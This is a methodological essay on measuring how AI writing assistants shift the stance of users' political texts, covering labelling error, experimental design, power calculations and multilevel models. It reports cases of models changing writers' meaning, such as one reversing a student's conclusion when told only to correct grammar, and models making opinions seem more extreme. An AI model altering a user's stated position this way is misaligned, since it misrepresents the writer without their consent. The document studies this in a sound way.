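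Language models can also label too many texts neutral. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small open models label 280 tweets about abortion, of which 67.5% were against. One model found only 27.9% against, and the other two found 43.9%. Kotte tried four prompts, and even the best combination of model and prompt reached only 53.9%. Larger models may well do better, but the same bias could affect a result in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. GPT-4o judged essays on whether money leads to happiness, and the share it called neutral was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on AI than among those who wrote without it. If GPT-4o tends to mistake polished, measured prose for neutrality, part of that difference is labelling error.

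Model judges are often very consistent. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) cites a study by Bojic and colleagues in which GPT-4 was more consistent than human raters on political stance and sentiment. But a judge can consistently make the same mistake. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a benchmark of models' bias on international conflicts, two people rated pairs of answers without seeing the judges' ratings. On randomly chosen pairs, kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 between the two people and 0.69 between them and Claude. Adding pairs selected for strong disagreement lowered these figures to 0.75 and 0.50.

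Such mistakes can make groups look different when they aren't. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) used 20 combinations of model and prompt to label whether 2,459 YouTube replies were rational. Human coders had found no significant difference in rationality between replies to satirical videos and replies to other videos. Every combination rated the replies to satire as more rational, and most differed significantly from the human result. Choosing the combination with the best overall performance score didn't help, and for rationality it made the bias worse.

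In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Those models are now old, but the risk of a wrong conclusion was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance, and a writing AI's effect will often be small enough to fall there.

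### Clearer prose and stronger opinions

An AI can make a text clearer without changing its position, and the clearer text may be wrongly scored as more supportive. Tsirtsis and colleagues' classifiers can make this error because the study uses their confidence that a text is in favour as a measure of how strongly it is in favour. In one example, a supporter of Hillary Clinton asks her campaign to stop sending emails and adds a hashtag promising to vote for her anyway. Qwen3-32B rewrites the request more cheerfully, and the score rises from 0.718 to 0.984, although the writer intends to vote for Clinton in both versions.

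In another example, a tweet listing the commandments against murder, adultery and theft scores 0.242 on support for atheism. Ministral's version, which presents them as God's protection, scores 0.065. Both texts are religious, but Ministral's is just easier to recognise as religious.

Human readers may also mistake confident, clear writing for extreme opinion. In Röttger and colleagues' data, writers who seemed more confident also seemed more extreme in their opinions (a correlation of 0.60), as did those who seemed clearer (0.52). AI assistance raised apparent confidence by 7.8 points and clarity by 9.5. If scores for confidence and extremity vary by similar amounts, a writer who seems 7.8 points more confident would typically seem about 0.60 × 7.8, or 4.7, points more extreme, close to the observed increase of 4.5. This is only suggestive, because people with extreme opinions may write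 more confidently.

This is an error only if the study is measuring the position the text takes, rather than the stance readers perceive. To score the position itself, the researcher needs coders who follow a written rule. Under such a rule, they could record what the text supports and with what exceptions, and rate its clarity and confidence separately.

### Noise in the original scores

The size of the regression to the mean that noisy original scores cause is easy to calculate. If the errors in the original and new scores are unrelated, the expected score of a faithful paraphrase is

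expected new score = mean + reliability × (original score − mean)

If scores have a mean of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.8, a text that scored 0.9 the first time should score 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.82 the second time, and a text that scored 0.1 should rise to 0.18.

These movements cancel in a random sample of all texts, but they bias the average directional shift when the researcher picks texts by their original scores, for example to study only strongly worded posts. One solution is to score each original twice, using one score to sort the texts into groups and the other as the baseline for measuring change. With ten readers per text, five can supply each score.

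This solution fails with a classifier, because running it again on the same text gives the same answer. Its errors come from features of the wording, such as a misleading hashtag, so they change only when the wording does. To estimate the classifier's reliability, a researcher can instead correlate its scores for the original texts with its scores for faithful paraphrases.

### Dropping texts because of their scores

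Tsirtsis and colleagues left out edits that changed sides. They also kept only originals that the ensemble placed on the same side as human labellers had. Both filters use the scores that the study compares, so they select on the outcome.

Requiring a correct score for the original removes texts near the middle that scoring errors pushed across it, but keeps those that errors pushed outwards. Faithful paraphrases of the remaining texts would therefore tend to score closer to the middle than the originals. In a balanced sample, these shifts cancel out if the ensemble is equally accurate on both sides, but otherwise they bias the average.

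Dropping edits that switch a post's side can have a much larger effect. Suppose 100 posts all score 0.3, and an AI moves 60 of them to 0.7 and the other 40 to 0.35. The average shift is 0.26, but it appears to be 0.05 if those 60 are dropped.

Tsirtsis and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they included the edits that changed a text's side, because these changes mostly followed the bias already found in the main analysis. On the death penalty, for example, gemma-3-12b-it turned 21.8% of the arguments in favour into posts against, and only 0.3% went the other way. This check supports the direction of the reported shifts more than their size. It also kept the filter on originals.

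Some of the apparent changes of side may be scoring errors. On feminism, GPT-5.6-luna seemed to turn 18.8% of the posts against into posts in favour, while 0.9% went the other way. The ensemble misclassifies about 18% of human-written tweets on feminism, so the 18.8% alone is weak evidence of a real change. But random errors would go in both directions, so either the model really changed the posts' stance or the ensemble tends to classify polished prose about feminism as supportive. People would have to read a sample of the posts to find out which.

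It is safer to choose the originals by their human labels, keep every edit in the main analysis, and ask writers separately which edits they would accept.

### Placebo paraphrases

A placebo test measures how much rewording alone changes the scores. The researcher asks skilled editors to reword a random sample of originals without altering the position or its strength. Other people check that the stance is unchanged, and the researcher then scores the paraphrases with the usual instrument. If the paraphrases score 0.02 higher than the originals, about 0.02 of the AI's apparent shift is probably an artefact of rewording.

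The paraphrases must be as polished as the AI's versions, because rough ones would show the effect of noise but not of clearer prose. The human revisions in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* are close to a placebo, but the students were responding to expert feedback on their arguments and could change their positions.

### Correcting the estimate with hand labels

A more general remedy is to have people label a random subsample of texts from every arm of the study, without knowing which arm each text comes from. Suppose a classifier scores AI-edited texts as 0.06 more in favour than human ones. In the hand-labelled subsample, its scores are too high by 0.03 for the AI texts and by 0.01 for the human texts. It therefore overstates the shift by 0.02, and the corrected shift is 0.06 − 0.02 = +0.04.

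If the researcher had labelled only human texts, they would have subtracted 0.01 from both groups and still reported the wrong answer, +0.06. Statistical models of scoring error can have the same flaw. For example, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) extends its model to treatment effects by assuming that error rates are the same in both groups, which is doubtful when the treatment changes the prose.

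The calculation above applies prediction-powered inference to each arm. This method subtracts the machine's average error in the hand-labelled sample from the average machine score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the result is unbiased for any sample size, provided the labelled texts are representative and the labels are right.

Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, extends the idea to regressions. It gives every text a corrected score:

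corrected score = predicted score + (hand label − predicted score) / probability of hand labelling

The second term applies only to hand-labelled texts. If the researcher labels a random 10% of texts, each labelled text stands for ten texts, so its error counts ten times. A text with a predicted score of 0.8 and a hand label of 0.7 therefore gets a corrected score of 0.8 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.2. This makes no sense for a single text, but the corrected scores are right on average, so the researcher can use them in a regression.

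The precision of the corrected estimate usually depends mainly on the number of hand labels. Suppose the classifier's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and people label 500 texts in each of two arms. The standard error of the correction is then 0.2 × √(2/500), or about 0.013. With a very large number of machine-scored texts, the 95% confidence interval for the shift of 0.04 runs from about 0.015 to 0.065. With 100 labels per arm, it would run from about −0.015 to 0.095 and include zero. Narrowing the interval to 0.01 on either side of the estimate would take about 3,100 labels per arm, however many texts the classifier scored.

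Baumann and colleagues found that corrections of this kind brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the share of real effects that the analysis missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two correction methods with limited numbers of expert labels and found a trade-off between bias and variance. Researchers should therefore decide how small a shift they need to detect and choose the number of hand labels accordingly.

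*Who Is the Regression About?* recommends starting with a blind pilot in which a person and a language model both label a few hundred texts using a written rule. The pilot shows where the classifier's errors vary most, so the next round of labelling can concentrate on those texts.

### Raters as a source of clustered error

A rater's habits can affect all the texts they score, just as an interviewer's habits can affect all their interviews. One rater may read almost every text as strong support, while another rarely uses the ends of the scale. If differences between raters account for 10% of the variance in scores and each rater scores ten texts, the design effect for the average score is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9.

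A researcher comparing arms can remove much of this error by giving every rater a random mixture of texts from all the arms. A strict rater then lowers the scores in every arm equally. If one rater scores all the AI texts and another scores all the human ones, the researcher cannot separate the raters' habits from the AI's effect. Röttger and colleagues assigned paragraphs to readers at random, and differences between readers explained more of the variance in their models than differences between writers or propositions did.

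When one language model scores a whole dataset, its general severity matters little as long as it scores every arm, because the severity largely cancels when the arms are compared. In *Poli-Bias*, GLM-4.7 gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude's, yet the two judges ranked the evaluated models in nearly the same order. A tendency to score AI prose differently from human prose would not cancel. This risk is probably greatest when a model judges its own writing, as when GPT-5.4 rated its own arguments as stronger than human readers did. Using a judge from a different model family is a sensible precaution.

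Adding models to the panel helps less than adding people, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Stolwijk and colleagues found that their 20 combinations agreed more with one another than with the human coders. Results from the ensemble of Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest the same. Its five members were between 87.0% and 90.1% accurate on the single-sentence arguments. If five classifiers with 88% accuracy made independent errors, a majority vote would be right more than 98% of the time. The ensemble was right 90.1% of the time, practically the same as its best member.

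Human coders also share errors, especially on ambiguous texts, so two coders can agree on a wrong label. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a way to correct for this when expert time is scarce. In their main simulations, a classifier scores 50,000 texts and two coders label a random 10% of them. An expert then decides the label for up to a quarter of those, in some versions focusing on texts where the coders disagree. The expert's decisions are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the classifier's scores. When the coders' labels carried useful information, this method reduced the typical error of the estimate by 10–17% compared with using the expert's labels alone. The expert must also review some of the texts on which the coders agree, to catch the mistakes they share.

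## Randomly assigning writers to AI systems

Stance scores can show that AI-edited texts differ from unaided ones, but not that the AI caused the difference. Randomly assigning writers to systems can show whether it did, because chance alone then determines who uses which system. *The anchoring method* explains that random assignment also lets researchers account for interviewer variance with standard statistical models.

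Mahalanobis's interpenetrated design needs little change to work with AI systems instead of interviewers. Most of the work is deciding which systems to include and what to randomise.

### Choosing the arms

The simplest useful experiment has two arms, or conditions, one with no AI and one with the deployed model. The difference between the opinions expressed in the two arms is the model's whole shift. Each extra arm lets researchers answer another question but leaves fewer writers for the other arms.

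| Arm to compare with the deployed model | What the comparison shows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The whole shift, including any part that all models share | Some writers may secretly use another AI |
| A rival model | Whether changing provider would change the shift | A large sample, because models may differ little |
| An earlier version | Whether an update changed the shift | The provider may have withdrawn it |
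| The same model with altered instructions | Whether the operator could reduce the shift without a new model | Many possible wordings to test |

Writers in the no-AI arm should have the same chance to revise their drafts as everyone else. Suppose texts in the AI arm move 5 points between draft and final version, while those in the no-AI arm move 1 point in the same direction. The AI then accounts for only 4 of the 5 points.

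Secret AI use in the no-AI arm also lowers the estimate. If a fifth of that arm opens a chatbot in another window and gets the same 5-point shift, the two arms will differ by only 4 points. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, disabled copying and pasting when they tested people's unaided writing, which at least makes secret AI use harder.

People assigned to the AI arm may also decline to use the AI. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, researchers randomly assigned 55 of 100 participants to a group that could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked while writing an essay. Twelve of the 55 refused to let it generate any of the essay. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who generated less than 40% of their text with it, and the other 27 as heavy users. The finding that heavy users wrote more neutral essays comes from comparing those 27 with the no-AI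 group. The 27 were not randomly assigned to be heavy users, and people who rely heavily on AI to write an essay may care less about the question in the first place.

The safe comparison keeps everyone in the arm they were assigned to, whatever they did there, and estimates the effect of offering the AI. Dividing that estimate by the share of people who used the AI gives the effect among users. If the offer shifts the average by 2 points and 78% of people use the AI, the effect among users is 2 / 0.78, or about 2.6 points. This calculation assumes the offer has no effect on the rest, which is doubtful if some of them ask the AI for information or criticism and then write the text themselves, as people did in the pilot for this experiment.

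An arm with altered instructions is the easiest to add, but an instruction is a poor guide to what the model will do. The same researchers gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's feedback on each, and tried five instructions, ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because their perks did not outweigh their cons. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, reversed this reasoning and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. An operator who gives a model that instruction therefore still needs to measure the shift in opinion.

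### Randomising writers, messages or periods

Randomising writers is the simplest option. Each person stays in one arm throughout, so nothing they see in one arm can affect what they write in another. But the estimate is less precise, because differences between people remain in the comparison and posts by the same person tend to be alike. Suppose each user writes 20 posts, and stable differences between users account for 40% of the variance in stance. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.4 = 8.6, so one person's 20 posts carry about as much information as two or three posts by different people.

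Randomising messages avoids this because each writer appears in every arm. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, a guide to experiments that sample both people and the materials they respond to, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) show that this design always gives more statistical power than keeping people in separate arms. They also warn of order effects, carryover from one condition to the next, and participants who guess the purpose of the study. In a real product, a button that behaves differently from one post to the next may also annoy users.

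An operator can also switch the whole platform between arms, for example by choosing one at random each day. This helps when writers influence one another. If both arms ran at the same time, a user without the AI might read AI-edited posts and reply with similar opinions, which would make the difference between the arms look too small.

When periods are randomised, the number of periods limits precision, however many posts each contains. Suppose the news makes the platform's average stance vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points. A two-week trial with seven days in each arm has a standard error of at least 2 × √(1/7 + 1/7), or about 1.1 points, so it would reliably detect only shifts of 3 points or more. A sixty-day trial could detect shifts of about 1.4 points, if switching the AI off one day fully removed its influence by the next.

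Whichever unit the researcher chooses, it helps to randomise separately within groups that are likely to differ, such as languages or communities. Schnell and Kreuter (2005), in *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, did this with neighbourhoods, using an interpenetrated design in 160 small areas across Germany for a survey on fear of crime. More than one interviewer worked in each area, so they could compare interviewers who had questioned similar residents. For most questions, the interviewers accounted for more of the similarity between neighbours' answers than the neighbourhoods did.

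### Keeping an unaided draft

The best experiments also collect an unaided draft from every writer. The draft has to come before the writer sees any AI text, because exposure can change how people write.

In an experiment by Lira and colleagues, 2,238 people took a short lesson on professional writing. Some then practised rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, some practised without it, and the rest didn't practise. Everyone later rewrote a new letter unaided, and those who had practised with AI did 0.38 standard deviations better than those who had practised alone. The advantage was just as large a day later. In another experiment, people who only looked at an AI-revised letter improved as much as those who had practised with the tool.

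These experiments measured quality rather than stance, but clearer prose can itself change a stance score. AI may also affect stance more directly. According to *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), experiments increasingly show that writing with AI can change the opinions people hold afterwards. Such a change would carry over into what they next write without AI.

Researchers can't remove spillover with a standard correction, because its direction depends on the task. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading experiment in which people who had lost access to an AI solved 76% of the remaining problems, compared with 89% for people who never had it. But in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less educated participants still did modestly better on follow-up questions after losing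 access to the AI, and neither education group did worse.

If the AI shifts texts by 5 points and writers' later unaided texts by 1 point in the same direction, comparing the AI texts with those unaided texts will show a shift of only 4 points. This can happen even when writers finish each draft before seeing the AI version of it. A writer who covers three topics drafts the third after seeing AI text on the first two. Collecting all three drafts before showing any AI text solves the problem, but makes the session long and tiring. Another solution is to randomise the order of topics and check whether the first one gives the same result as the others.

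Asking for a draft may also change the effect under study. Someone who has just put an opinion into words is probably more likely to notice that the AI has altered it than someone who typed a few notes. To check this, the researcher can let a randomly chosen group within the AI arm skip the draft. If the average stance of that group's final texts differs from that of the rest of the arm, the drafts have influenced the result.

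### A model experiment

In the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues, run between 13 June and 21 July 2025, 1,501 UK adults, representative of the census in age, gender and race, each gave their opinion on three political propositions. The researchers drew the propositions at random from a pool of 100. One stated that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory for all eligible citizens.

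For each proposition, the writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote its own paragraph from one of these three inputs. When the input was the full paragraph, the researchers instructed the model either to improve it or to rewrite it. They paired models and inputs at random, so that every writer encountered all three models and all three types of input.

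Next, writers edited the AI's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, and chose which version they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone. A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated paragraphs from a pool of 10,008, which contained the unaided paragraphs, the AI's paragraphs and about 1,000 edited versions. Nobody told the readers that AI might be involved.

With AI assistance, writers seemed over 4 points more extreme and over 7 points more confident on 100-point scales. The three models shifted particular impressions by different amounts, but none was consistently the worst.

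Few writers tried to undo these changes. They edited the AI's paragraph in 23% of cases, and the edited version was typically 96% similar to the AI's. They preferred the AI's text to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Yet on average they rated the acceptability of AI making their political views seem more extreme at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer.

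Assigning topics at random prevents people from choosing the ones on which AI helps them, but it also makes the experiment less like ordinary posting. The writers rated their own knowledge of the issues at a median of 56 out of 100. Schnell and Kreuter argue that interviewers have more influence when a topic is unfamiliar or the respondent has no settled answer. If the same holds for writing AIs, people who post about issues they know well may shift less than these participants did.

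The experiment had no group that revised its own paragraphs without AI, so it can't show how much a second human attempt would have changed readers' impressions. The headline result also measures a shift in extremity, so we can't tell from it whether the models favoured the left or the right. The data are public, so other researchers could estimate the shift to the left or right by reversing the scores for one side's propositions.

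### Testing ways to reduce the shift

Röttger and colleagues then used the same procedure to test remedies. In late 2025 they randomly assigned 669 new writers to see one of three warnings or none. One warning said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. Another described effects writers welcome, such as clearer writing, and the third described both. Writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing a version.

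None of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it. This rules out a large improvement from warnings but not a modest one. Each group had only about 150 to 185 writers, so a warning that raised the edit rate by 5 percentage points would probably have gone undetected.

The next experiment, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, changed the AI's behaviour instead. Each writer was given three conditions in random order: the usual AI, an AI with extra instructions, and a method called reranking. The AI worked only from bullet points, because the extremity shift had been largest with them.

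The extra instructions told the AI that writing assistance makes opinions seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should preserve the writer's stance. The extremity shift was 7.4 points without these instructions and 6.2 with them, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.08). Newer models may respond better. Liu and colleagues obtained a much larger reduction with GPT-5.4, but they also raised its reasoning effort when they changed its instructions.

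Reranking aims to find the most faithful of ten versions written by the AI. One model predicts how strong an opinion readers would see in each version. A second model uses the writer's bullet points to predict how strong an opinion readers would have seen in the writer's own paragraph. The system picks the version with the smallest weighted gap between the two predictions. The weight is 0.688 if a version seems too extreme and 0.448 if it seems too moderate, matching the shares of writers who objected to each. For example, a version 3 points too extreme scores 0.688 × 3 = 2.06 and one 4 points too moderate scores 0.448 × 4 = 1.79, so the system would choose the more moderate one.

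Reranking cut the extremity shift from 7.4 points to 3.4, even though the second model's predictions were off by about 9 points on average. But it also reduced how often writers preferred the AI's text, from 59% to 49%, and shrank the AI's effects on apparent confidence and clarity by about 27%. An operator that wants to keep its users satisfied therefore has little incentive to adopt reranking.

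These experiments all used models available in mid-2025, so the estimates will soon be out of date, but the same procedure would work with any model. Two further studies, in June 2026, measured how the original paragraphs affected readers' trust and opinions.

### How much crossing is enough

Crossing writers with topics means each writer covers several topics and each topic has several writers. Without crossing, a statistical model can't separate the writer's effect on a text from the topic's. In the main experiment, each writer covered three propositions, and each proposition had about 45 writers.

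In *Separating Interviewer and Area Effects Using a Cross-Classified Multilevel Logistic Model*, Vassallo, Durrant and Smith (2016) simulated surveys in which interviewers and areas both affected whether people responded. They varied the number of areas each interviewer worked in and checked how well a multilevel model recovered the two effects. About three areas per interviewer gave good estimates, and adding more areas brought little or no further gain. The simulations used a yes-or-no outcome, but the rule probably carries over to stance scores, which contain more information.

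Crossing AI models with topics is even easier, because one model can write about every topic in the study. Vassallo and colleagues also found that estimates improve with more interviewers, even if the number of areas and the total sample stay the same. But a study of three or four models can't benefit from this, even if every model writes about every topic.

A researcher who wants to generalise to other models should therefore test more models, with fewer texts each. Suppose the true shift has a standard deviation of 1 point across models, paired differences between draft and final text have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the budget allows 6,000 pairs. With three models, the standard error of the estimated average shift across possible models is √(1/3 + 400/6,000), or about 0.63 points. With twelve, it falls to about 0.39.

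However, the estimate for each model is less precise, with a standard error of about 0.9 points instead of 0.45. The gain would also be smaller if the twelve models came from only a few families.

Using many topics helps for the same reason. Judd and colleagues show that, if each person makes the same number of responses, giving every participant different materials always provides more statistical power than giving everyone the same ones. With 30 participants and 15 responses each, that would require 450 topics instead of 15. Few researchers could write 450 good political propositions, so drawing three at random from a pool of 100 is a sensible compromise.

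### How many writers and topics

Suppose a researcher wants to detect an average shift of 2 points on a 0–100 scale. Within a topic, the paired differences between draft and final text have a standard deviation of 20. The AI's true shift also varies from topic to topic, with a standard deviation of 3, so it might be 5 points on gun control and −1 on tariffs. If the study spreads n pairs evenly over T topics, the variance of the estimated average shift is

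τ²/T + σ²/n

where τ = 3 and σ = 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, δ must be at least 2.80 standard errors. (This is 1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the power.) Solving for n gives

n = σ² / [(δ/2.80)² − τ²/T]

With δ = 2, the variance can be at most (2/2.80)², or 0.51. The topics contribute part of the variance, so there must be enough pairs to keep the total within this limit.

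| Topics | Variance due to topics (9/T) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.75 | No number is enough |
| 18 | 0.50 | About 40,000 |
| 24 | 0.375 | About 3,000 |
| 36 | 0.25 | About 1,540 |
| 100 | 0.09 | About 950 |

With 36 topics, for example, n = 400 / (0.51 − 0.25), or about 1,540. Twelve topics are too few because their variance of 0.75 already exceeds the 0.51 allowed. Even with millions of writers, a twelve-topic study would have at most a 64% chance of detecting the shift.

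Judd and colleagues say this ceiling surprises many researchers, who assume that enough participants will eventually ensure adequate power. They cite a meta-analysis of one field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items for them to respond to.

If the researcher cares only about the 12 topics in the study, the topic term drops out, so there is no ceiling and about 785 pairs are enough. A platform that wants to know how its AI changed posts about a particular referendum could use this smaller number, but it couldn't generalize the result to other issues.

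The formula slightly underestimates the number of pairs needed because it treats the amount of variation between topics as known. Having to estimate that variation raises the requirement to about 1,730 pairs for 36 topics and barely changes it for 100 topics. Collecting several texts from each writer also raises the requirement slightly. If each writer contributes three pairs and differences between writers account for 5% of the variance in shifts, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.1, which raises the original requirement of 1,540 pairs to about 1,690, from about 565 writers.

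A study without drafts needs many more writers. Comparing separate groups of assisted and unassisted writers on 36 topics would take about 4,800 people per group if stance scores have a standard deviation of 25. Detecting a 1-point difference between two models also takes a large sample, about 6,300 pairs per model, even if the difference is the same on every topic. Under the same assumptions, a study with the 4,503 pairs and 100 propositions of Röttger and colleagues could detect an overall shift of about 1.2 points.

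All these numbers assume that the stance scores are unbiased. If a classifier does the scoring and the researcher corrects it with hand labels, the correction adds its own error. In the earlier example with 500 labels per arm, that error was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.3 points here. The study's total error can be at most 0.71 points (2/2.80), so the correction alone would exceed the limit. For a study of this size, it may be simpler to have people score everything. With ten readers per text and ten texts per reader, 1,540 pairs would need about 3,080 readers.

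### Experiments inside a live product

Recruited writers know they are in a study and have little at stake. The company that runs a product can avoid both problems by experimenting on its ordinary users. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns users to different versions of a feature, such as two models behind the same button. In a holdout, it gives the feature to everyone except a small random group.

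If a 1% holdout of a million users has no AI and everyone writes one post, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.25 points, for scores with a standard deviation of 25. That is precise enough to detect a shift of 0.7 points on the issues people wrote about. The operator can maintain the holdout for months, long enough to see whether users start to reject the AI's suggestions as they become familiar with them. After an update, it can also leave a random group on the old version, which separates the effect of the update from the effect of the news.

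Outsiders can't do any of this. They don't control who sees the button, and they usually see only the published post, not the draft or the suggestions the user rejected. They can call the same model directly, as Röttger and colleagues did with default settings, but a product may add hidden instructions, which can change how far it shifts opinions.

The operator still has to analyse the results carefully, because the feature may affect who posts. Suppose 500 users on each side of an issue post in the holdout, while 700 supporters and 500 opponents post in an equally large group with the AI. The share of supportive posts is then 50% in the holdout and 58% in the AI group, even if the AI changes nobody's stance. The operator can see this from the drafts in the AI group, which already lean towards support before any editing.

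Consent is harder to obtain from a product's users than from recruited participants. Participants in the study by Röttger and colleagues had signed up for research, and two institutions had reviewed the study's ethics. Users have typically agreed only to general terms of service, and people who read their posts haven't agreed to anything. The concern is greatest when the experiment could change what people say about politics without their noticing.

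The ethical risk of random assignment depends on what each group is given. A holdout only withholds an optional tool and may be the only way to discover that the tool is shifting opinion. Comparing two models the company would be willing to release adds little risk beyond that of releasing either one. Secretly giving users an assistant built to favour one side, as some laboratory experiments do with recruited participants, would be very hard to justify.

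An operator can tell users that it varies its writing features at random and let them opt out before it assigns them to an arm. The estimate then applies only to those who stay, but the comparison between arms remains fair. Letting people leave after assignment is more likely to bias the estimate, because those who dislike the AI's edits would leave one arm and not the other.

Drafts raise a separate privacy problem because they contain things people decided not to publish. The operator could score them automatically and delete them at once, but then no one could check the classifier against a hand-labeled sample. It could instead ask a random sample of users for permission to keep their drafts, ideally before they write. People who agree may write differently from those who refuse, so the operator should compare the two groups' published posts before relying on the labels.

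## Fitting a multilevel model to the scored texts

This kind of experiment produces a table with one row per text, giving its stance score, writer, topic and arm. Subtracting the average score without AI from the average with AI usually gives a reasonable estimate of the shift. A correct standard error is harder to get, because texts that share a writer, a topic or a draft tend to resemble one another. A multilevel model accounts for these resemblances and also estimates how much the shift varies across topics.

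### The model term by term

A model for an experiment with several writers, topics and arms is

yᵢₖₐ = μ + wᵢ + tₖ + βₐ + dₐₖ + eᵢₖₐ

where yᵢₖₐ is the score of the text that writer i produces on topic k in arm a. Suppose unaided texts average 50 (μ). One writer tends to score 12 points above average (w), and the proposition is popular, which adds 6 (t). The AI adds 3 points on average (β) and another 2 on this topic (d). The model then expects a score of 73. If the text scores 68, the residual e is −5.

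| Term | What it absorbs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| μ | The average score without AI | There is no baseline for the other terms |
| wᵢ | The writer's tendency to score high or low on every topic | Intervals are too narrow if each writer stays in one arm, and too wide if each writes in all of them |
| tₖ | The popularity of the proposition | If one arm has more texts on popular topics, the AI seems to have caused the difference |
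| βₐ | The arm's average shift | The model does not answer the question |
| dₐₖ | How far the arm's shift on this topic differs from its average | The interval is too narrow for any claim about other topics |
| eᵢₖₐ | Everything else, including scoring errors | The model would have to fit every text exactly |

Each writer covers several topics, and different writers cover the same topics, so w and t are crossed random effects. The writer term is useful only if all propositions are scored in the same political direction. Otherwise a consistently left-wing writer scores high on half of them and low on the other half, and the estimate of w is near zero.

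Analysts often leave out the arm-by-topic term d, which can make the standard error of the average shift much too small. For example, with 3,000 pairs of draft and final text spread over 12 topics and a standard deviation of 20 points within topics, the standard error without d is 20/√3,000, or 0.37 points. If the true shift varies between topics with a standard deviation of 3 points, the correct standard error for issues in general is √(9/12 + 400/3,000), or 0.94 points.

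It is best to build the model in steps. Hox (1992), in *Modeling Interviewer Effects with Multilevel Models*, did this with the pace of 515 interviews by 20 interviewers. In the first version, which had no predictors, the estimated variance was 0.68 between respondents and 0.11 between interviewers, so ρ was 0.11/0.79, or 0.14. Adding the respondent's age and loneliness, and whether the interview took place by telephone, reduced the total unexplained variance from 0.79 to 0.61. The interviewers' part fell from 0.11 to 0.08, so some of the apparent difference between interviewers was due to whom they interviewed and how. An analyst studying a writing AI can make the same comparison by adding the stance of the unaided draft as a predictor.

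### Repeated generations from one draft

A language model gives a different answer each time, so researchers often have it edit the same draft several times. These texts are not independent, because they start from the same words. The multilevel model therefore needs an additional draft-level term, shared by every text edited from the same draft.

Suppose an AI edits 200 drafts 15 times each, giving 3,000 texts. The average change differs between drafts with a standard deviation of 15 points, and repeated edits of the same draft vary with a standard deviation of 10. The correct standard error of the average change is √(225/200 + 100/3,000), or 1.08 points. An analyst who treated all 3,000 texts as independent would get √(325/3,000), or 0.33. If the AI caused no average shift, that analyst would still report a significant one about 55% of the time.

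Generating more edits per draft also adds little precision. In this example, the standard error is 1.27 points with one edit per draft and 1.11 with five, and it would be 1.06 with an unlimited number. Doubling the number of drafts to 400, with one edit each, would reduce it to 0.90. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) offers some support for these proportions, finding that differences between items account for more of the variation in language models' judgments of political statements than random sampling does.

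A simpler method is to average the scores of all edits of each draft and analyse one number per draft. This loses almost nothing if every draft has the same number of edits.

### Fixed and random effects for AI systems

A fixed effect is a separate number for each AI system, estimated from that system's texts alone. A random effect treats the systems as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. β should be fixed if the question is about one named model and random if it is about writing AIs in general.

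The average shift across models can be estimated much more precisely than the shift of a new model can be predicted. Suppose models shift stance by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between models. A large study might estimate the average as 4 points, with an interval from 3.5 to 4.5, but the next model to appear could still shift stance by anywhere from 0 to 8 points.

A study of only three models can hardly estimate the standard deviation of the shifts across models. If the three shifts are 2, 4 and 6 points, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 1.0 to 12.6 points. The estimate can also be zero when the models differ. If the true standard deviation is 1 point and each model's estimated shift has a standard error of 1 point, the usual method gives an estimate of zero 39% of the time. The analyst might then wrongly conclude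 that all models behave alike.

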